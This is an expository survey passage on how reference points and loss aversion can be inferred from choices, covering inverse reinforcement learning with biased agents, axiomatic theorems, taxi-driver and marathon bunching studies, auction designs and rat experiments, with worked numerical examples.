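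Prospect bias was the only one of the eight biases that was never more informative than rational behavior, at any strength or number of observed steps. With 30 steps, the most informative bias was optimism, in which the simulated person overestimated the probability of good outcomes.

Chan and colleagues gave the simulated person with prospect bias a felt value of log(1 + r) for a positive reward r, and −k log(1 + |r|) for a negative one, where k sets the strength of loss aversion. Whether this bias can reveal anything about the zero depends on the candidate rewards. If no candidate is negative, k has no effect in the random environments, since all other rewards there are 0. The paper doesn't state the four candidate values, so the poor result in those environments may have nothing to do with loss aversion.

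The paper does state the values for a second experiment, which had similar results. In this grid of 25 squares, two squares had unknown rewards between 0 and 4, and falling into a hole always gave −10. Neither unknown reward could be a loss, so the strength of loss aversion affected only the hole, whose reward the observer already knew.

The bias affected the unknown rewards mainly by shrinking the differences between them. A reward of 4 is four times as large as a reward of 1, but its felt value is only about 2.3 times as large. This may have made the candidates harder to distinguish, although Chan and colleagues don't test this explanation.

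A more relevant test would use candidates that differ by an offset. Suppose a person chooses between a certain payoff and a gamble, and the observer considers two cases equally likely. In the first, the certain payoff is 0 and the gamble gives an even chance of −2 or +3. In the second, all the payoffs are 5 higher. The person has per-step loss aversion with a reference point at 0, and chooses by the softmax rule with a temperature of 1. In the first case, the gamble is worth 0.5 less than the certain payoff, so the person takes it 38% of the time. In the second, it is worth 0.5 more, so the person takes it 62% of the time.

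A single choice is weak evidence, but after 30 independent choices the odds in favor of the correct offset would typically be about 40 to 1. If the person had no loss aversion, the gamble would be worth 0.5 more in both cases and the odds would stay at 1 to 1. So loss aversion can make behavior more informative than rational choice, if the candidate offsets fall on different sides of the boundary and the observer knows everything else.

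Chan and colleagues also tested what happens if the observer gets the bias wrong. Treating a biased person as rational but noisy could lead to worse conclusions than ignoring the behavior and keeping the initial probabilities. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength often led to much better conclusions.

### When the reward and the utility are both unknown

Lazzati and Metelli call the joint problem, which they leave open, the most interesting and challenging version because it requires the fewest assumptions.

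A major difficulty is that the agent responds to its running total of rewards, which the observer can't calculate without knowing the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli consider adding the past to the state so that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would apply. With unknown rewards, the state would have to include the entire sequence of earlier states and actions, and the number of such sequences grows exponentially with episode length.

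If only the offset c is unknown, this difficulty is much smaller. After three steps, the agent's running total is 3c higher than the observer's, whatever the agent did in those steps. The observer can still tell which histories have equal totals and how far apart the others are, but not the level of the totals or, therefore, the level of the reference return.

Singh and colleagues learned both a cost function and an attitude to risk, but under the attitudes they allowed, the offset does not affect the agent's choices. An agent with a fixed reference return would not fit their model, and an observer could recover its offset only under the conditions given earlier for whole-return loss aversion.

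Those conditions still assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing an agent's policy in more environments can't resolve the ambiguity if its departures from rationality are unknown.

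## What choices alone can establish about a reference point

Economists usually know which outcomes a person faces, because these are amounts of money or goods, but they don't know the level the person compares them with. The question is whether choices alone can establish where on the money scale losses begin.

Theorists have found ways to locate a reference point that stays the same across all the choices, without assuming anything about where it is. But if the reference point can move from one choice to the next and nobody records it, almost any behavior can be explained in terms of gains and losses. Calculations without a named source are original to this section.

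### Locating the boundary by curvature

Under prospect theory, the slope of the gain-loss function, its curvature, and the person's treatment of probabilities can all change at the reference point. Schmidt and Zank (2011), in *A Genuine Foundation for Prospect Theory*, use the change in curvature. They consider the change in slope, or kink, a promising alternative but leave it for later research because a person's utility for money may have kinks of its own. For example, someone who owes 40 dollars in rent tonight may care much more about the fortieth dollar than the forty-first, without comparing anything with a reference point. Some definitions of loss aversion also compare gains with losses of the same size, so they can't be applied until the reference point is known.

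The theorem assumes that the person can rank all gambles consistently, prefers more money to less, and doesn't change their ranking abruptly when payoffs change slightly. It also assumes that the gambles depend on at least three possible events.

The key axiom, consistent diminishing sensitivity, concerns steps in money that a person values equally. Suppose two gambles depend on the weather, and the first pays more if it stays dry. If it rains, the first pays 21 dollars and the second pays 24, and the person is indifferent between the gambles. The step from 21 to 24 then exactly makes up for the second gamble's disadvantage in dry weather. If the rain payoffs change to 24 and 29 and the person is still indifferent, the step from 24 to 29 is worth the same as the step from 21 to 24. The payoffs must keep their order from best to worst so that the weight on rain doesn't change.

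Equally valuable steps must get longer as payoffs move away from the reference point in either direction, and a step's length can't depend on which gambles the experimenter used to measure it. The axiom requires that, for every payoff, either equally valuable steps everywhere above it get longer as payoffs rise, or those everywhere below it get longer as payoffs fall. If both patterns occur, exactly one payoff meets both conditions, and this is the reference point.

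For example, suppose the reference point is 20, and felt value is the square root of a gain or minus twice the square root of a loss. The payoffs 21, 24 and 29 have felt values of 1, 2 and 3, so equal steps in felt value correspond to steps of 3 and 5 dollars. The payoffs 19, 16 and 11 have felt values of −2, −4 and −6, and the equal steps again correspond to 3 and 5 dollars. A different λ would change the felt values of the losses but not this pattern.

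If the steps get longer all the way up the scale, the person looks like someone with ordinary risk aversion. Schmidt and Zank describe this case as a reference point at minus infinity. Their method also doesn't work for a gain-loss function made of two straight lines, because equally valuable steps on the same side of the kink have the same length.

### Locating the boundary by the treatment of probabilities

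Werner and Zank (2018), in *A revealed reference point for prospect theory*, use probability weighting instead, so outcomes don't have to be numbers and could be states of health, for example. The weighting functions for gains and losses, w⁺ and w⁻, both apply here to the probability of getting a given outcome or a better one.

A probability β is a "probability midpoint" between α and γ if raising the chance of the best prize from α to β is worth as much to the person as raising it from β to γ. If the person weights probabilities by a function w, then w(β) is the average of w(α) and w(γ); otherwise β is the average of α and γ. Under prospect theory, the midpoint doesn't depend on the outcomes used to measure it if they are all gains or all losses, but it may change if some are gains and others are losses.

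Suppose a person's reference point is 40 dollars, which the experimenter doesn't know. The gain-loss function has slope 1 for gains and 2 for losses, with w⁺(p) = p² and w⁻(p) = p. The best payoff is 100, the worst is −100, and M is a payoff in between. The experimenter proceeds as follows:

1. Offer M for certain, or a gamble with a 40% chance of 100, a chance q of −100, and M otherwise. Adjust q until the person is indifferent.
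2. Replace the certain M with a 40% chance of 100 and M otherwise. Keep q fixed, and raise the gamble's chance of 100 to the level γ at which the person is indifferent again.
3. Repeat with a lower M.

In each round, raising the chance of 100 from 0 to 40% is worth as much as raising it from 40% to γ.

| Middle payoff M | Chance q of −100 | γ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.0% | 56.6% |
| 40 | 3.4% | 56.6% |
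| 20 | 10.7% | 64.9% |

When M is 60 or 40, the extra chance of 100 replaces a payoff that isn't a loss, so only w⁺ matters. When M is 20, it replaces a loss, and w⁻ affects the answer too. The jump in γ shows that the reference point is above 20 and no higher than 40. If the experimenter knows that the reference point is one of the listed payoffs, it must be 40. The experimenter can work this out without knowing λ or either weighting function.

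Werner and Zank prove that this kind of search has a sound basis. Three of their premises are like Schmidt and Zank's: the person ranks gambles consistently, prefers better odds, and has preferences that don't change abruptly as probabilities vary. The fourth applies to two gambles that have the same chance of yielding some outcome or anything better. If the same amount of probability is moved from that outcome to the next worse one in both gambles, the person's preference between them stays the same.

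The fifth premise allows probability midpoints to change in only one place, and two separate changes would refute prospect theory. At each point in the list of outcomes, the midpoints must be consistent among the better outcomes, among the worse ones, or both. With at least four outcomes, these premises imply prospect theory, apart from some cases with extreme attitudes to the best or worst outcome.

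If w⁺ and w⁻ are the same function, γ does not change at the reference point, so this method cannot find it. If the person in the example had used p² for losses as well, γ would have been 56.6% in every row, even though λ would still be 2. Werner and Zank show that such a person behaves exactly like someone with a single weighting function and no reference point, whose utility for money has a kink at 40. The loss-averse agents in most of the earlier examples weight outcomes by their actual probabilities, so this method would find no reference point for them either. An observer can still find the kink in their utility, but has to assume that it comes from a comparison with a reference point.

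The two functions can differ even if a person uses the same formula for gains and losses. Under Prelec's formula with η = 0.5, a 1% chance of the worst loss counts as about 12%. The 99% chance of avoiding it therefore counts as 88%, while a 99% chance of a gain counts as 90%. Noise in people's answers could easily hide this difference. Werner and Zank leave it to experimenters to decide how large a difference counts as a real change.

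When the functions do differ, behavior also fixes the zero of felt value. In the example, a 40% chance of 100 has a decision weight of 0.16, and a 60% chance of 20 has a weight of 0.6. The weights add up to 0.76, so adding 10 to every felt value would raise the value of this gamble by 7.6 and that of a certain payoff by 10. That could change the person's choice, so the constant added to felt value is no longer arbitrary. But fixing this constant doesn't determine what reward the person attaches to 40 dollars.

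The boundary between losses and gains may also not be one of the available outcomes. Werner and Zank give the example of payoffs from −50 to 100 with 0 left out. If the reference point is 0, the agent treats probabilities differently for losses and gains, but no payoff equals the reference point.

### What happens if the reference point can move

Both theorems require the reference point to be the same in every choice. *Preferred Personal Equilibrium and Simple Choices* (Freeman, 2016) shows in a three-line proof that, without this requirement, a reference point can explain any choices.

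Suppose someone picks tea when offered tea or coffee, but picks coffee when water is also available. No fixed strict ranking of the drinks explains both choices. But suppose each drink is worth 1 to the person when it is the reference point, and 0 when another drink is. If tea was the reference point the first time and coffee the second, both choices were the best available. Any set of choices can be explained this way, by taking each chosen option as the reference point for that choice.

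A theory of where reference points come from can rule out some choices. *The Revealed Preference Implications of Reference Dependent Preferences* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006) examines Kőszegi and Rabin's theory for one-time choices without risk. In that theory, a personal equilibrium is a plan the person would carry out if they expected to. As Freeman restates the result, personal equilibrium allows exactly the choices of someone who compares options in pairs but whose comparisons needn't be fully transitive. Such a person might prefer tea to coffee and coffee to water, yet be equally happy with tea or water.

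An option chosen from a larger set must remain acceptable in a smaller set that still contains it, which rules out the switch from tea to coffee. But an observer who sees only choices that pass this test has no reason to think a reference point is involved, because comparisons that are not fully transitive explain those choices equally well.

The theory makes more distinctive predictions if the person always picks the best of the available equilibria. Freeman gives an example with λ = 3:

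- Option A pays 1,000 dollars for certain.
- Option B gives an even chance of 0 or 2,900.
- Option C gives a half chance of 0, a quarter chance of 2,000 and a quarter chance of 4,100.

The person chooses A when offered A or B, but chooses B when C is also available. Someone who expected A, the certain 1,000, would value it at 1,000 but C at 1,050, so they would switch to C and couldn't stick to a plan to take A. Of the two plans they could carry out, B has a value of 0 and C a value of about −263, so they choose B. Adding C therefore changes their choice even though they don't take it. This prediction depends on a specific rule for forming reference points, so observing the switch would support that rule together with loss aversion.

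### Two conditions for testing the theory on purchases

Freeman's proof uses rather strange preferences, but requiring more reasonable ones doesn't rule out much consumer behavior. Blow and Crawford (2026) show in *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences* that preferences with reference points can fit almost any data on the prices a shopper faces and the quantities the shopper buys, unless two conditions hold.

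The first condition is that reference points are "modelable", meaning that a researcher can predict them precisely from the available data. For example, a researcher might use a worker's average daily earnings as the worker's earnings target.

To see what happens without this condition, consider a shopper who buys apples and bread on two days:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Apples bought | Loaves bought | Cost |
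|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Day 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only 8. A shopper with fixed preferences who wants more of both goods can't have made both purchases. But suppose the shopper's reference point on each day was that day's basket, with each extra item counting as a gain of 1 and each missing item as a loss of 3. On day 1, the shopper could give up a loaf to buy two apples, for a gain of 2 and a loss of 3, or give up two apples to buy a loaf, for a gain of 1 and a loss of 6. Both trades are a net loss, so the shopper keeps the basket. The same is true on day 2 with the goods reversed.

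Blow and Crawford prove the general result in much the same way, by placing the reference point at whatever the consumer bought. Their consumer is loss-averse and always wants more of each good, so an economist would not find these preferences bizarre. But the fit is not evidence of loss aversion, because the reference points come from the purchases they are meant to explain. Blow and Crawford suggest that this freedom to choose reference points may be why estimates of taxi drivers' earnings targets were unstable when a researcher treated the targets as unknowns.

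The second condition is constant sensitivity. Suppose a taxi driver compares two working days that both fall short of the driver's targets for earnings and hours. Under constant sensitivity, changing the targets doesn't change which day the driver prefers, as long as both days still fall short of both targets. More generally, the reference point can affect the ranking of two options only by changing which of their features are gains and which are losses.

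A curved gain-loss function violates this condition. Suppose the felt loss is the square root of the shortfall in earnings, and the driver can earn 150 dollars or work two more hours and earn 180. The extra 30 dollars reduce the felt loss by 2.6 if the target is 200, but by only 1.6 if it is 250. If working the two hours is as unpleasant as a felt loss of 2, the driver works them under the lower target but not under the higher one, although both 150 and 180 dollars fall short of either target.

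Without constant sensitivity, the driver's preferences with a target of 200 may have nothing to do with their preferences with a target of 201. Even if every reference point is known, only observations with exactly the same reference point can contradict each other, just as they would for an ordinary consumer. Blow and Crawford acknowledge that fitting the data may require preferences that jump between nearby reference points. They haven't worked out how much of the data would still fit without such jumps.

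Schmidt and Zank's theorem relies on diminishing sensitivity, which Blow and Crawford have to exclude. The results are compatible because they concern different evidence. Schmidt and Zank allow any number of choices between gambles with one fixed reference point. Blow and Crawford have a limited record of purchases during which the reference point may move, and they note that experiments offering other kinds of choices can reveal more than purchases do.

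### Testing a candidate reference point

The test by Rees-Jones and Wang is an experiment of this kind. It checks whether a candidate reference point, such as a goal, satisfies the symmetry between payoffs and reference points described earlier, but it doesn't search for the reference point.

The same simulated person, with λ = 2 and no curvature, chooses between a certain 0 and an even chance of winning 2 or losing 1, with Δ added to all payoffs. Here the person's reference point is the goal r. The table shows how often the person takes the gamble.

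| | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0 | 50% | 69% | 84% |
| Δ = 1 | 69% | 50% | 69% |
| Δ = 2 | 69% | 69% | 50% |

Moving one cell down and one to the right raises both Δ and r by 1, so Δ − r and the choice frequency stay the same. On a graph with r on the horizontal axis and Δ on the vertical axis, the frequency is constant along each straight line of slope 1. These lines are its level sets. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the two variables affect the frequency only through Δ − r.

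Suppose the person ignores the goal and always uses a reference point of 0. Every column is then the same as the first: 50%, 69% and 69%. Raising Δ and r together from 0 to 1 now changes the frequency from 50% to 69%, which is evidence against the goal being the reference point.

The test doesn't require a value for λ because it compares frequencies with one another, not with a prediction. If λ were 3, the 50% in the first table would become 31% in all three cells. The gains and losses are the same in each cell, so any gain-loss function gives all three the same frequency. Even a group of people with different values of λ produces the diagonal pattern, provided they all use the goal as their reference point and the experimenter assigns Δ and r at random.

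The statistical test has two stages. The first compares the best fit that uses only Δ − r with a fit that can use Δ and r in any way. If the unrestricted fit is sufficiently better, the candidate fails. The second stage checks that the frequency of taking the gamble varies across cells. A person who doesn't care about gains and losses might take the gamble 69% of the time in every cell, which fits the diagonal pattern but doesn't support the candidate. In simulations with 300 people making four choices each, under the median set of assumptions about people's preferences, a true reference point passed 95.5% of the time and a false one passed 4% of the time.

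A correct candidate can also fail the test if people's direct utility for money curves noticeably over the range of payoffs. Rees-Jones and Wang expect little curvature if the range is narrow. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, partly because the test can't distinguish between candidates that differ by a constant. So the test can show that a person's reference point rises and falls with the goal, but not where that point is.

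The experimenter has to observe the candidate reference point r to calculate Δ − r. The candidate also has to vary. If everyone had a goal of 1, the table would have only one column, and any frequencies in it would be consistent with a function of Δ − r.

Finally, the candidate reference point must vary independently of Δ. Under Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, it cannot do so in the basic test, because raising the payoffs also raises the expectations that serve as the reference point. Rees-Jones and Wang provide a modified test for that case.

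## Estimates of reference points and loss aversion from data

Economists have looked for reference points in race times, tax balances, taxi drivers' shifts, auction bids and choices between gambles. A few study designs let them locate the boundary between gains and losses from the data alone, but in most they start with one or more candidate reference points and check how well these fit the data.

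The location of the boundary between gains and losses matters even to a researcher who only wants to know λ, how much steeper losses are than gains. Suppose a person is indifferent between keeping what they have and a coin flip that loses 40 dollars or wins 80. If the boundary is at their present wealth, λ is 2. If it is 20 dollars lower, keeping their money is a gain of 20 and the flip gives a gain of 100 or a loss of 20, so λ is 3. λ is also 3 if the boundary is 20 dollars higher. The accuracy of an estimate of λ therefore depends on the assumed reference point. Rees-Jones and Wang cite a meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues (2020) in which only 18 of 522 estimates of loss aversion used reference points based on expectations.

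As before, the gain-loss function has slope 1 for gains and 2 for losses unless stated otherwise. Calculations without a named source are original to this section.

### Bunching at a target

If people can adjust an outcome by changing their effort, a kink at the reference point causes more of them to end up exactly there than otherwise would. Economists call this bunching.

Suppose marathon runners compare their times with a target of 240 minutes. Saving a minute is worth 2 to a runner who is over the target, because it reduces a loss, and 1 to a runner who is already under it. The effort of saving another minute, measured in the same units, is a tenth of the number of minutes already saved. A runner keeps saving minutes until the next one takes more effort than it is worth, which happens after saving 20 minutes if the runner is still over the target and 10 if the runner is already under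 it.

| Time without effort | Minutes saved | Finishing time |
|---|---|---|
| 245 | 10 | 235 |
| 250 | 10 | 240 |
| 255 | 15 | 240 |
| 260 | 20 | 240 |
| 265 | 20 | 245 |

Every runner whose effortless time is between 250 and 260 minutes finishes in exactly 240 minutes. If there are 100 runners for each minute of effortless time, about 1,000 finish at the 240-minute target, compared with 100 for each minute elsewhere.

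The pile is at 240 for any λ above 1, so a researcher can find the boundary without knowing λ. To estimate λ from the size of the pile, the researcher also has to know how quickly the cost of effort rises. If the cost rose twice as fast, λ would have to be 3 to produce the same 1,000 runners.

Allen and colleagues (2017) applied this method to marathon runners, and Rees-Jones (2018) to tax balances. A taxpayer who still owes money may search harder for deductions than one who is due a refund, so a kink at zero would leave more people than expected with a balance near zero.

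Rees-Jones and Wang consider bunching arguably the leading method for locating a reference point precisely, but they point out that it depends on a sharp change in slope and needs very large samples. In the runners example, if the value of a minute falls gradually from 2 to 1 between 245 and 235 minutes, nobody has a special reason to stop at 240. The finish times then form a broad hump of 200 runners per minute across that range instead of a spike. In a small sample, the hump would be easy to miss and its center would be hard to locate.

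### Taxi drivers and their targets

Many taxi drivers choose their own hours, so economists can study how long they choose to work on good and bad days. Camerer and colleagues (1997) found that drivers in New York City worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. Ordinary labor theory predicts the opposite unless extra income greatly reduces the desire to work. Camerer and colleagues proposed that drivers decide their hours one day at a time and aim for a daily income.

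For example, suppose a driver aims to earn 200 dollars and, after h hours of work, continuing costs the driver 3.50h dollars per hour. Each dollar earned has a weight of 2 below the target and 1 above it.

| Earnings per hour | Hours without loss aversion | Hours with a target of 200 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 25 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 40 | 11.4 | 11.4 |

At 20 or 25 dollars an hour, the loss-averse driver stops when he reaches his income target, so he works fewer hours on the 25-dollar day. At 40 dollars an hour, the target no longer affects when he stops, because working well past it is worthwhile.

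If the driver expects a good day, the earnings target may rise too. Blow and Crawford explain that under Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, a driver who fully anticipates higher earnings works longer, as in ordinary theory, and only unexpected changes make earnings bunch around the target.

Henry Farber (2005, 2008) studied newer records from New York, covering 13,461 trips in 584 shifts by 21 drivers between June 1999 and May 2001. Farber estimated each driver's income target along with the model's other parameters. This model fitted better than one without targets, but the estimated targets were unstable, and Farber took this as a reason to doubt that the model was useful.

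Crawford and Meng (2011) reanalyzed the same data, replacing the unknown targets with values calculated from each driver's record. They also added a target for hours, so that working longer than expected counts as a loss. This avoided the instability but required assuming where the boundary between gains and losses was. Later researchers have set the target in other ways. Thakral and Tô (2021) used a target that adapts over time, and Crawford and colleagues (2025) asked drivers directly about their expectations.

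Blow and Crawford's 2026 reanalysis of Farber's data asks whether targets help once the researcher stops assuming particular formulas for drivers' preferences. For each driver, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Predict the driver's targets for a shift, for instance from the average of the driver's other shifts.
2. Sort the shifts into groups, according to whether earnings and hours were above or below their targets.
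3. Look for preferences that make every shift the best available choice within its group. The preferences may differ between groups.
4. Check that the driver couldn't have done better by working enough more or fewer hours to end up in another group.

The test depends on an awkward choice about how to count waiting time, which takes up about 25% to 40% of a shift. If an hour spent waiting for passengers counts as an hour of work, the lines showing the combinations of earnings and hours available on different days never cross. No driver's choices can then be inconsistent, so every driver passes. Blow and Crawford treat waiting as a fixed cost and count only driving time. Counted this way, 14 of the 21 drivers made choices that don't fit any stable preferences over earnings and leisure. Most of the seven who passed had few recorded shifts, so they had few chances to make inconsistent choices.

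Blow and Crawford could explain almost all of most drivers' choices with a model that includes targets. But adding targets makes a model more flexible, so it would fit better even if the drivers had none. To allow for this, they measure how close a driver's choices come to fitting the model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtract the probability that random choices would fit exactly. If a driver's closeness is 0.9 but random choices would fit exactly 60% of the time, the model scores 0.3.

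The table compares models that include targets with the standard model, which has none, using results averaged over all 21 drivers. A driver's targets for each shift are averages over that driver's other shifts.

| Targets | Average advantage in score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Hours and earnings | 0.029 | 0.58 |
| Hours only | 0.051 | 0.45 |
| Earnings only | −0.010 | 0.82 |

None of these differences is distinguishable from zero. When Blow and Crawford used the previous shift as the target, the hours-only model did significantly worse than the standard one, by 0.064.

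The results vary widely between drivers, which the averages don't show, and many of the individual comparisons are weak evidence. For the seven drivers with the most shifts, the researchers couldn't compute how close either model came. Another six drivers had ten shifts or fewer. Among the remaining eight, the model with targets for both hours and earnings scored higher for five and the standard model for three, a difference that could easily be chance.

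Blow and Crawford conclude that neither model is better overall and that it would be wrong to rule out targets in advance. That seems fair, but it does not locate any driver's boundary. The data cannot even show whether drivers aim for a level of earnings. Targets for hours mattered more than targets for earnings, although most earlier work concentrated on earnings. If a driver's losses begin at the tenth hour, a researcher would need to look for a kink in hours rather than in earnings.

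### Six rules in competition

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these difficulties because the researcher chooses the options. In *Searching for the Reference Point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) gave 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova 70 choices between gambles. A third of the participants, drawn at random, played one of their choices for real and won 330 lei on average, more than half the average weekly salary in Moldova at the time.

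The researchers compared six rules that a person might use to set a reference point:

- The status quo: the person counts everything they could win as a gain.
- The security level: the highest amount that the person can be sure of getting by choosing the right gamble.
- The cautious rule's opposite: the lower of the two gambles' best payoffs.
- The most likely payoff in the choice.
- The expected value of each gamble.
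- The gamble itself: the person compares each outcome with every outcome the gamble might have produced, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's theory.

For example, suppose gamble A gives an even chance of 0 or 100, while gamble B gives 40 with probability 0.9 and 90 with probability 0.1. In Baillon and colleagues' model, the value of a gamble is its average payoff plus the average felt value of its gains and losses. Without curvature or probability weighting, the six rules give the following values:

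| Rule | Reference point | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 100 | 90 | A |
| Security level | 40 | 40 | 50 | B |
| Lower of the best payoffs | 90 | −35 | −45 | A |
| Most likely payoff | 40 | 40 | 50 | B |
| Expected value | 50 for A, 45 for B | 25 | 40.5 | B |
| The gamble itself | Each possible outcome | 25 | 40.5 | B |

A single choice can't distinguish between all six rules, so the researchers picked gambles for which the rules predicted widely different reference points. They then estimated the probability that each person used each rule, and that person's loss aversion (λ), curvature, probability weighting and tendency to choose at random. The method assumes that people resemble one another to some extent, which helps to estimate λ because a single person's choices often determine it poorly.

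According to the estimates, 30% of people used the status quo as their reference point and another 30% used the security level. A further 20% used the gamble itself, 10% the lower of the best payoffs, 6% the expected value and 1% the most likely payoff. For 107 of the 139 people, one rule had a probability of at least half. The estimate of the loss aversion coefficient λ for the group was 2.34, close to the usual value of 2.25.

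Every payoff in the experiment was positive, so people whose reference point was the status quo faced no losses. Any estimate of their λ must come from the rest of the group and from the chance that they used another rule.

The estimated λ also varied with the rule people used to set their reference point, from 0.50 among those who used the lower of the best payoffs to 2.44 among those who used the expected value. A λ of 0.50 means that gains count twice as much as losses. These people might really be optimists, as Baillon and colleagues suggest. But the same choice can imply a different λ at a different reference point, so the estimate depends on having identified their rule correctly.

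The ranking of the rules was fairly robust. The status quo and the security level together accounted for 60% to 75% of people in every version of the model the researchers tried. The split between the other rules was less robust. Removing probability weighting from the two rules that give each gamble its own reference point cut the share of people whose reference point was the gamble itself from 20% to 10%, and raised the security level's share to 44%.

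The results also depend on which rules for setting the reference point were tested. In another version of Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, the reference point is the option the person ends up preferring. Baillon and colleagues left this rule out because their method couldn't estimate it. A person who used it, or who aimed for a round number, would have been assigned to some other rule or to none.

### Goals and average earnings

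Rees-Jones and Wang ran their own test on 1,001 members of an American survey panel in December 2020 and January 2021. Each person made 20 choices between a sure payment and a coin flip. In one of the five basic versions, the sure payment was $3.40 and the coin flip gave $2.00 or $4.80. The experimenters then shifted all three payoffs by a random amount, usually less than 50 cents up or down.

Before making their choices, everyone read two more numbers, a goal for their bonus and the average bonus of a group they were asked to imagine belonging to. Both numbers were random and varied from person to person, typically falling about 70 cents from 3.40. One treatment then displayed the goal in large red type above every choice, another displayed the average in the same way, and a control treatment displayed neither.

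A candidate passes the two-stage test described earlier if its first-stage p-value is high and its second-stage p-value is low.

| Number on display | Candidate | First-stage p | Second-stage p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Goal | 0.26 | 0.36 | Fails |
| Neither | Average | 0.11 | 0.46 | Fails |
| Goal | Goal | 0.78 | 0.00 | Passes |
| Goal | Average | 0.51 | 0.52 | Fails |
| Average | Goal | 0.49 | 0.69 | Fails |
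| Average | Average | 0.70 | 0.16 | Fails |

The goal passed when people could see it, and the average never passed. The experimenters found no candidate that broke the symmetry between payoffs and reference point. All five failures came in the second stage, where they found no sign that people's choices depended on the distance from the reference point.

This result is expected from a wrong candidate reference point in this design. The candidates varied much more than the payoffs did, and about 89% of the variance in the distance between the two came from the candidate. If people ignored the candidate, most of the variation in the distance would not affect their choices, so their choices would look almost unrelated to the distance.

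Rees-Jones and Wang leave open the possibility that average earnings are sometimes a reference point, as other experiments suggest. People may adopt an average because they turn it into a goal, and here they already had one. Or asking people to imagine a group may not be enough. Either way, the experiment is a warning for studies of taxi drivers, which often use an average of past earnings as the target because it is easy to calculate.

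### Auction bids

In the experiments so far, the researcher knew how much money each outcome was worth. In an auction for an object, only the bidder knows what the object is worth to them. In *Detection, Identification, and Estimation of Loss Aversion*, Banerji and Gupta (2014) designed an auction that can reveal both this value and the bidder's loss aversion.

Banerji and Gupta started from the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, in which a person names a bid and a random draw then sets the price. If the price is no higher than the bid, the person buys the object at that price. The bid affects whether the person buys but not what they pay, so someone without loss aversion should bid what the object is worth to them. Banerji and Gupta changed the procedure so that they could lower the chance of winning with a given bid.

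Suppose the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum, and the object is worth 10 dollars to the bidder. The bidder has λ = 1.5 and feels gains and losses over the object but not over money. After bidding, they come to expect the chance of winning that their bid gives them, so not getting the object is partly a loss, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's theory.

| Highest possible price | Bid without loss aversion | Bid with λ = 1.5 |
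|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 10 | 7.50 |
| 40 | 10 | 6.67 |

When the chance of winning is below one half, a slightly higher bid raises a loss-averse bidder's hopes more than it protects the bidder from disappointment, so the bidder bids less as the maximum rises. In this model, only a value of 10 and a λ of 1.5 fit the bids of 10 and 6.67, so two bids are enough to find both unknowns.

Banerji and Gupta prove more generally that the distribution of bids uniquely determines both the distribution of the bidders' values and λ. Their experiment showed the predicted drop in bids. An earlier version of the study, *Do Auction Bids Betray Expectations-Based Reference Dependent Preferences?*, points out that the drop wouldn't occur with standard preferences or if the reference point were the status quo. The design therefore tests whether expectations are the reference point and also measures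 λ. But the measurement depends on having the right theory of expectations, and a different theory could give a different λ from the same bids.

A later experiment supports the idea that expectations about the object are responsible. *Loss Aversion and Competition in Vickrey Auctions* varied the number of rivals, which also changes a bidder's chance of winning. Bids for real objects fell on average as the number of rivals grew, but the number of rivals had no effect on bids for a prize with a fixed cash value. A cash prize and the price are both money, so a bidder can subtract one from the other, whereas a bidder may feel the loss of a real object separately from the money saved. To estimate loss aversion, a researcher therefore has to know which outcomes a person adds together before comparing them with a reference point.

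This contrast fits poorly with Baillon and colleagues' finding that only a minority of participants used their expectations as the reference point. However, their gambles paid only money and their participants had little time to form expectations, so the two results may apply to different situations.

### Rats and drops of water

Rats can't report a goal or read a number on a screen, so the experimenter is in much the same position as an observer of an artificial agent. Constantinople and colleagues (2019) found in *An Analysis of Decision under Risk in Rats* that rats share many of the biases that prospect theory describes in people.

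*Lateral orbitofrontal cortex promotes trial-by-trial learning of risky, but not spatial, biases* describes a task of this kind. A rat starts a trial by poking its nose into the middle of three openings. Clicks from the left and right then signal whether each side offers 6, 12, 24 or 48 microliters of water. Flashes of light signal the probability of getting it, from no flashes for 0 to ten flashes for certainty. One side is always certain and the other is usually a gamble. The rat chooses a side and, if it wins, gets the water a tenth of a second later.

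The experimenter knows the volume and probability of every water reward but has to infer how much the rat values the water and what the rat compares it with. No outcome is worse than getting no water, so loss aversion could affect the rat's choices only if the rat's boundary between gains and losses were above zero.

Suppose a rat chooses a certain 24 microliters of liquid over an even chance of 48 or nothing. If its boundary between gains and losses is at 24, the gamble offers a gain of 24 or a loss of 24, and a rat that weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) would refuse it. But a rat with its boundary at zero would also refuse it if each extra drop were worth less than the one before. To distinguish the two explanations, the experimenter needs choices over many volumes and, as with people, an assumption about the shape of the value function.

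The rats also kept learning from outcomes. They were more inclined to gamble after a gamble had paid off, although they could learn everything they needed to know about the next trial from its cues. Prospect theory alone assumes stable preferences, but Constantinople and colleagues reproduced both the biases and the effects of earlier trials with a reinforcement learning model. This suggests that an observer shouldn't treat an animal's choices as independent, since a recent win may change a choice without any change in the reward.

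### What each design had to know beforehand

All these designs got their estimates by fixing something else in advance:

| Design | What the researcher knows or assumes | What the data can add |
|---|---|---|
| Bunching | People can adjust the outcome, and nothing else changes abruptly at the same point | The position of the boundary, and λ if the cost of adjusting is known |
| Taxi drivers' shifts | A formula for the targets | Whether targets help to explain the driver's hours |
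| Competing rules | A list of rules, and the shapes of the gain-loss and weighting functions | The most likely rule, and λ |
| Goals and averages | A candidate that varies independently of the payoffs | Whether the reference point moves with the candidate |
| Auction bids | A theory in which expectations set the reference point | The object's value to the bidder, and λ |
| Rats' choices | The volumes and probabilities, and the shape of the function | How the rat values water and weights probabilities |

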